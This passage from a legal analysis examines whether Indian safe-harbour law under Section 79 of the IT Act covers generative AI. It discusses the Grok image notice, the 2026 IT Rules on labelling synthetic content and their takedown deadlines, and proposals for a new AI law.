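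There is also a practical argument for extending safe harbour to generative AI. In *Shreya Singhal*, the Supreme Court protected platforms partly because they could not judge millions of takedown requests. An AI company likewise cannot check millions of pictures by hand, and if it were liable for all of them, it might refuse to generate a good deal of lawful satire and art.

### The case against coverage

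The same definitions pose a difficulty for AI companies because Parliament used "generates" in defining an originator but not an intermediary. The words "any service" may be broad enough to cover generating content, but a court could reasonably read them as covering only services like those of the telecom companies, web hosts and search engines listed after them.

The larger problem is that a prompt contains very little of the finished picture. A user may write ten words, and the model supplies the face, the pose and the background. Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images* points out that the picture depends on training data, the model's configuration and content filters, all of which the company controls. It is hard to call such a picture third-party information in any ordinary sense, or to say that the service has not selected what it contains. The comparison with *MySpace*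 fails here because that site's users uploaded finished songs.

Opponents of coverage can also cite a provision in the Act's electronic-commerce chapters. *Section 11 in The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000) attributes a record to the originator if it came from a system that the originator programmed, or had someone program, "to operate automatically". A chatbot is such a system, and the company, not the user, had it programmed.

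Section 11 does not settle the question, because it attributes records to an originator and the Act excludes intermediaries from that category. Applying it therefore requires first deciding whether the AI company is an intermediary, which is the point in dispute. The section was also written for a different purpose, to let a business that receives an automated order treat the order as coming from the firm that set up the system. Still, it shows that automation alone does not separate a company from what its system sends, which weakens the argument that an AI tool merely responds to prompts.

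A legal commentary on Mondaq goes further and argues that a company running its own model can be assumed to know what the model can do, so "actual knowledge" of a particular picture matters less. *MySpace* suggests, however, that general awareness is not enough. The argument is stronger under the fifth question, at least for a company that advertises an undressing tool and so arguably induces the unlawful use.

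The case against safe harbour coverage is stronger for material that a model composes, but much depends on where the unlawful part came from. A user who pastes in a defamatory paragraph and asks for a Hindi translation has supplied the accusation, even though the service changes the words. If a user asks who a local politician is and the chatbot generates a false criminal record, the accusation came from the model. In photo editing, the model's contribution can range from sharpening a picture to replacing the clothes in it.

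### The government's position

The government has left the question open. The India AI Governance Guidelines, which MeitY published in November 2025, say that the Act's definition of an intermediary is broad but that its application to systems that generate content is uncertain. They express doubt that the Section 79 exemption would protect many systems that generate or modify content, and recommend amending the Act to clarify how it classifies AI systems and who is liable for them. The Guidelines are policy advice and do not bind companies or courts.

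In July 2026, a member of the Lok Sabha asked whether chatbots were intermediaries and whether the government would issue guidelines to distinguish AI systems that give access to third-party content from those that generate their own. *AI Safe Harbour Rules* reported that the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied on 29 July that whether a service is an intermediary depends on its nature and functions. He did not adopt the proposed distinction.

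The government also has a reason to avoid saying firmly that generative AI services are not intermediaries. The due diligence duties apply to intermediaries, and Section 69A blocking orders can go only to intermediaries and government agencies, so an AI company outside the definition would lose its immunity but also escape these controls. Prasada told Parliament that the 2026 amendment requires intermediaries to stop users from creating unlawful synthetic content, which makes sense only if some services that generate content are intermediaries. This statement is useful evidence of how the ministry reads the Act, but it cannot settle the question, because a rule cannot widen a definition that Parliament wrote.

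Outlook Business reported that officials were reviewing in the same month whether AI companies should have this immunity at all, as part of work on a possible AI law. According to the Mondaq commentary, a 2025 regulation of the Securities and Exchange Board of India already makes every firm the board regulates solely responsible for the AI tools it uses, whether it built or bought them.

### The Grok notice

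The ministry came closest to testing the issue in January 2026, after people had been asking Grok to turn photographs of women into sexualised images. Grok is a chatbot made by X's affiliate xAI and built into X, where users can call on it in public posts. It posted the altered images publicly.

On 2 January MeitY wrote to X's chief compliance officer in India. It alleged that users were misusing Grok to create fake accounts and to produce and share obscene images and videos of women, and that X's safeguards had failed. The Tribune's *MeitY writes to X over "misuse of Grok AI" for obscene content* quotes the ministry as accusing X of a "failure to observe statutory due diligence obligations". According to JurisHour's *MeitY Issue Notice To X Over Alleged Misuse of Grok AI*, which gives the fullest account of the letter, the ministry also complained that X had not acted on a 29 December 2025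 advisory telling all intermediaries to review their compliance. It listed the privacy, obscenity and child-abuse offences that the images might involve, and reminded X of a duty under criminal procedure law to report certain crimes.

MeitY required X to review how Grok processed prompts and handled images, remove unlawful content, and suspend or ban offending users. It gave X 72 hours to report what it had done. The ministry warned that X could lose safe harbour if it did not comply, and that the company, its responsible officers and the users could all face legal action.

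The ministry later extended the deadline to 7 January. X said it had blocked the content the government had flagged, and promised to obey Indian law and act against accounts that prompted Grok to make such images. Officials found this insufficient because X had said little about changes to Grok itself, and they sent a second notice, according to Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns*. X then blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts, according to unnamed government sources cited in Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts*. The sources also said X had "accepted its mistake". In mid-January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

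MeitY's pressure on X worked quickly but left the law as uncertain as before. MeitY did not take X to court, and Supreme Court Observer reported that X still had its immunity. MeitY had based its whole argument on due diligence, the fourth question. It addressed X as a "significant social media intermediary" with an exemption to lose, so it never had to say whether Grok's pictures were third-party information. X had no reason to raise the point either, since MeitY's assumption favoured it.

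### Three services compared

Section 79 applies most easily to a video site that hosts a deepfake uploaded by a user, because the user made the video elsewhere and decided to publish it, and the site stores it on the user's behalf. Under *MySpace*, the site does not lose its immunity by compressing the video or placing an advertisement beside it. It must still follow the IT Rules, not help the uploader break the law, and remove the video after a court order or valid government notice. The site's defence is weakest on its recommendation system, which MeitY's November 2026 proposal targets. If an algorithm recommends the video to people who never looked for it, a claimant could cite *DRS Logistics* and argue that the site selected the receivers.

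The second service is an app platform that offers an image model built and run by another company. The Mondaq commentary argues that the platform remains an intermediary because the other company controls the training and the output. That seems right if the platform passes prompts and pictures along unchanged. The argument is weaker if the platform sells the model under its own name, adds hidden instructions to users' prompts or adjusts the filters, because it then helps determine what the picture contains. The model's developer must answer the six questions for itself, and all the arguments against coverage apply to it.

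A chatbot that makes an image and posts it publicly has the weakest claim to safe harbour. The user's request arguably initiates the transmission, but the model composes the picture and the company designed the system to publish it to everyone. The service would therefore have difficulty showing that it selected neither the content nor the receiver. If it passed those tests, it would still need to show due diligence and prompt removal. Removal is also less effective than on a video site, because the next user can request the same picture. A chatbot that shows its output only to the person who asked has a somewhat stronger claim, because it has not chosen a wider audience.

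Corporate structure could complicate the third case. If one company runs the chatbot and another runs the social network, the network can argue that the chatbot is just another account and its posts are third-party information. A court might accept that argument for an outside developer's bot, but would probably be more sceptical if the network had built the bot into its own buttons and menus. When an ordinary user copies the picture and posts it again, the network hosts that new post and can claim safe harbour in the usual way.

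As of December 2026, no Indian court appears to have decided whether Section 79 protects a service for content that its own model generates. The Bombay High Court considered a related question in *Arijit Singh v. Codible Ventures* (2024), where a singer sued over AI tools that cloned his voice. In an interim order, the court held that offering a tool to convert any voice into a celebrity's without permission violated the celebrity's personality rights. It did not decide whether the companies behind such tools could claim safe harbour.

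## The 2026 rules on synthetic content and the debate over replacing the Act

On 10 February 2026 MeitY amended the IT Rules to deal with deepfakes directly. The amendment, notified as G.S.R. 120(E), took effect ten days later. On 26 February MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected two places where the notification had cited only the code of criminal procedure and left out the BNS, which defines the offences. The ministry also published answers to frequently asked questions (FAQ), condensed in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, which explain how it reads the amendment but have no legal force.

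### What counts as synthetic

Rule 2(1)(wa) defines "synthetically generated information" as audio or visual material created or altered with a computer so that it appears real. The material must also show a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from a real one, according to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*. A cloned voice or a realistic picture of someone at an event that never took place qualifies, but a cartoon of the Prime Minister does not. A photorealistic picture of an empty beach arguably falls outside the definition too, because it shows no person or event.

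Mondaq's *MeitY Notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* notes that the definition is technology-neutral, so it also covers forgeries made by hand in editing software, without AI.

The exclusions cover routine or good-faith editing, the preparation of documents and training materials, and tools that translate or improve accessibility. Editing is excluded only if it does not "materially alter, distort, or misrepresent" the original, according to the FAQ quoted by ThePrint, so brightening a wedding video is exempt, but changing the bride's clothes may not be.

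Text on its own is also outside the definition. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, included synthetic text among the threats from deepfakes when he described the rules to the Lok Sabha in August, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). But if a chatbot writes a false account of a politician's criminal record, the new rules do not require a label, and only the older duties on unlawful content apply.

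### Duties of services that create synthetic content

Rule 3(3) applies to intermediaries whose services let users make synthetic content. They must use "reasonable" technical measures to stop users producing unlawful material. The FAQ lists what they have to block:

- sexual material involving children, intimate images made without consent, and obscene content
- deceptive impersonation, such as a video of a person making a statement they never made
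- false documents and electronic records
- material that helps people prepare explosives or weapons
- fabricated recordings of events such as riots or election violence

The second category appears to cover the fake clip of a chief minister confessing to election rigging, so a service may have to block the video even though the police would struggle to charge its maker under the Act.

The service must clearly and prominently label any synthetic content it allows. It must also embed permanent metadata and a unique identifier so that investigators can trace the file. This requirement applies where possible, according to Singh (2026) in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*. A service may not offer a "remove watermark" button or an option to export without metadata. These measures should help with careless sharing but will do less against a determined forger, because a screenshot doesn't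 keep the original file's metadata.

All intermediaries must remind users of their rules at least every three months. Those that offer creation tools must also warn users about the legal consequences of misuse.

### Duties of large platforms

Rule 4(1A) also requires significant social media intermediaries to take three steps before a user's post goes up. They must ask the user whether the content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the content if either the user or the check identifies it as synthetic.

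A user who sets out to deceive will answer "no" when asked whether content is synthetic, so the scheme depends on the platform's check. MeitY has told the Delhi High Court that fake audio is hard to detect, and the penalty partly allows for this. A platform is deemed to have failed in its due diligence if it "knowingly" permits or promotes synthetic content that breaks the rules, or knowingly fails to act on it. A detection tool's error should therefore not by itself cause a platform to lose its safe harbour.

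### The new deadlines

| What the platform receives | Old deadline | Deadline since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or reasoned government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, sexual content, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Other complaints seeking removal of prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Other grievances | 15 days | 7 days |

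In the FAQ's example, a platform that receives a notice at 11 a.m. must comply by 2 p.m. DW reported that this three-hour deadline applies to content that the authorities consider illegal under any Indian law, although MeitY presented the amendment as a response to deepfakes. A notice about an ordinary written post therefore carries the same deadline.

### The dropped 10% label and the continuous one

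According to an article on Magzter, MeitY's first draft, from October 2025, required the label to cover 10% of a picture or video, or to come within the first 10% of an audio clip. MeitY dropped this and required a "prominent" label instead, which leaves the size to the platform. Some commentary still presents the 10% label as law, but it never took effect. The ministry also narrowed the definition after stakeholders objected to the draft's wording.

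On 21 April 2026, MeitY proposed that labels stay visible "throughout the duration of the content", according to ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026). Under the present wording, a platform could argue that a large notice in the first few seconds of a video is prominent enough. The new wording would rule that out, though it would not bring back a minimum label size. MeitY took comments until 7 May, and the proposal appears to have gone no further by early December.

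The continuous label was a late addition to the draft, which would also make MeitY's advisories binding and extend the government's oversight of digital news to ordinary users who post about current affairs. MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026) calls the changes "clarificatory and procedural in nature". Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) urged the government to withdraw the draft, arguing that it would treat these users like registered publishers and lead them to censor themselves. Human Rights Watch has the stronger argument, because applying the news code to people who had no duties under it is more than a clarification.

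### Do the rules go beyond the Act?

Critics of the ministry's rule-making argue that a rule cannot create a duty that the Act does not authorise. MeitY relied on Section 87, particularly its clauses on blocking under Section 69A and on guidelines for intermediaries, according to Chambers and Partners' *Government Notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026*. Section 79(2)(c) makes safe harbour conditional on due diligence and on "such other guidelines as the Central Government may prescribe". This gives the amendment a much firmer basis than the March 2024 permission requirement had.

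The government can also argue that the rules only set conditions for safe harbour, so a company that does not want this immunity could in theory ignore them. But no large platform could realistically do so, and a court might consider the effect of the rules as well as their form.

The labelling duty seems fairly safe from challenge, since it concerns how a service presents the content it carries. The duty to stop users creating unlawful content is more open to challenge, because section 79 deals with liability for other people's information, and a requirement to build a tool that refuses certain requests looks more like product regulation. It is also unclear how much a service must do, and Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content* lists the scope of "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" among the open questions.

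The amendment creates a further difficulty with Section 79(2)(b), under which an intermediary must not select or modify the information it transmits. A platform that screens every upload and labels some of them arguably does both. MeitY addressed part of this problem in the amendment, which provides that removing content in compliance with the Rules, including with automated tools, does not breach Section 79(2)(a) or (b). But the FAQ mentions this protection only for removal, not for labelling, and a rule cannot change what the section means in any case. A platform would probably do better to rely on *MySpace*, where automated processing did not count as modification.

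No court appears to have decided whether the synthetic-content duties go beyond what the Act allows. In the Sahyog litigation, the Karnataka High Court upheld Rule 3(1)(d), which the amendment later changed, in September 2025. The rule still allowed 36 hours then, so the judgment does not settle whether three hours is reasonable.

### Do short deadlines lead to over-removal?

Officials defend the shorter deadlines by saying that 36 hours was too long once content had gone viral. This is hard to dispute for intimate images, since most of the harm may happen in the first few hours.

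Singh reports the objection that platforms will rely on automated systems and take down lawful parody, satire and political commentary. The two main deadlines create this risk in different ways. When a court or an official sends a notice, the platform does not have to decide whether the content is unlawful, but it has little time to question the notice. The government responds that notices must now give reasons and come from senior officers, but reasons are of limited use to a platform that has three hours to read them, take legal advice and reply. X alone received about 160 government requests a day in the first half of 2025. At that rate, a company is likely to comply before disputing a notice, and may not dispute it at all.

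Under the two-hour deadline, the platform has to judge the complaint itself, because it comes from the person affected. Nudity is usually easy to recognise, but impersonation is harder because a politician's complaint about a satirical voice clone could look much like a fraud victim's complaint about a fake advertisement. A better rule might have kept two hours for intimate images and allowed longer for impersonation without nudity.

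The deadlines are also harder for small services to meet. A company with a few dozen employees needs someone on duty at night and on public holidays, just as a company with thousands of moderators does.

### Do the rules reach generative tools at all?

The new duties apply only to intermediaries, and it is unsettled whether generative services count as intermediaries. Nishith Desai Associates' *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* summarises the main duty as ensuring that users do not generate prohibited content with the intermediary's computer resource.

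The penalty for breaking that duty is losing safe harbour, which does not deter a company whose image generator never qualified for it. The rules are therefore weakest against the companies they most obviously concern. A company facing an expensive labelling order might prefer to argue that it is outside the Act, although it would give up its best defence in court.

Someone who runs a freely available model on a home computer may not be using an intermediary. In that case, the rules do not apply until the person uploads the result, and the platform's check is then the only safeguard.

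### From the Digital India Act to an AI law

The government had planned to settle such questions with a Digital India Act, which it announced in April 2022 as a replacement for the IT Act. At a consultation in March 2023, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, asked whether intermediaries should have safe harbour at all and suggested different rules for different kinds of service, but no bill followed.

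In December 2025 MeitY still preferred to rely on existing law for AI. By June 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was calling for a new AI law. On 8 October he promised a consultation paper within a month as the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) quotes him as calling deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society". On 23 October he told a conference in New Delhi that the risks of AI now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

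The ministry did not publish the consultation paper that month. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), published on 6 December, reports that the ministry attributed the delay to advances in AI models. The explanation is plausible in a year of rapid progress, but it could justify postponing an AI law indefinitely, since the models will have changed again by the time any draft is ready.

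### Amending Section 79

The smallest option is to amend the safe harbour section. It has support inside the government, though officials disagree on its scope, or at least have described it differently to different newspapers. In Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026), a senior official argued that a platform whose algorithms rank or suppress posts is "no longer just a pipeline" and should lose its blanket protection. Only peer-to-peer messaging services that do not interfere with content would keep it. The Indian Express, as summarised by Free Press Journal, reported that the government might confine safe harbour to internet providers, telecom operators and peer-to-peer messaging.

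A test based on ranking would cover Instagram and YouTube but not a chatbot that only answers its user, so the uncertainty over generative services would remain. A short list of protected services would exclude chatbots and, read literally, also web hosts and search engines, which the Act now names as examples of intermediaries.

Supporters outside the ministry include Vinay Sahasrabuddhe, a former Rajya Sabha member from the ruling BJP. In *Social media users also need a safe harbour* (2026), he argues that the protection dates from the era of bulletin boards and needs revisiting. The parliamentary committee on IT has also pressed for tougher action against platforms.

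Opponents are likely to include the technology industry and civil society groups. SFLC.in (2026) said in a statement on 6 November that the discussions also cover giving the government advance notice of changes to platforms' products. Critics have some reason to be suspicious of the politics. According to the Indian Express account, part of the establishment was concerned that algorithms had amplified the Opposition's message over the government's, and Instagram's role in student protests in July also influenced the discussions. If platforms were liable for every post they rank, they would have good reason to rank criticism of the government lower.

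The proposal would also weaken the government's existing method of control. Platforms follow the IT Rules largely because they want to keep safe harbour. If Parliament abolishes it, they will have less reason to label deepfakes or meet the two-hour deadline, unless the amendment adds penalties of its own. In *Just Rights For Children Alliance vs S. Harish* (2026), an order of 15 October on material depicting child sexual abuse, the Supreme Court called for proportionate penalties such as fines, with loss of safe harbour as a last resort. According to Free Press Journal's summary, the court considered losing the immunity too drastic for routine lapses and too weak a deterrent for persistent ones.

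Officials have also proposed letting victims of deepfakes and non-consensual images ask platforms directly for removal. Victims can already complain directly to platforms under Rule 3(2)(b), and the February amendment gives platforms two hours to act. But one of the officials told Business Standard that most such removals now require a police complaint or a court order, which suggests that the existing rule is either little known or not working. A new mechanism might put the right into the Act itself, where it would be harder to challenge.

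### Replacing the Act or passing a separate AI law

In 2022, the government's policy was to replace the whole Act. A new statute could define services that generate content, create offences that cover fabricated bodies and voices, and set fines for platforms. The main drawback is the time it would take. The IT Act also governs electronic signatures, cybersecurity and the blocking of websites, and a replacement would have to preserve these provisions without disrupting contracts or pending prosecutions. It would also reopen every dispute over online speech at once, which may be one reason the government has not published a Digital India bill in more than four years.

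A separate AI law now has the clearest political support, from Vaishnaw and, more cautiously, from the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan. It would leave the rules on electronic signatures unchanged and could divide responsibility between the company that trains a model, the company that offers it to the public and the person who uses it. But Section 79 overrides other laws, so an AI company sued under the new law could still claim safe harbour under the IT Act unless Parliament stated which prevails. The new law would therefore probably have to include at least a short amendment to Section 79.
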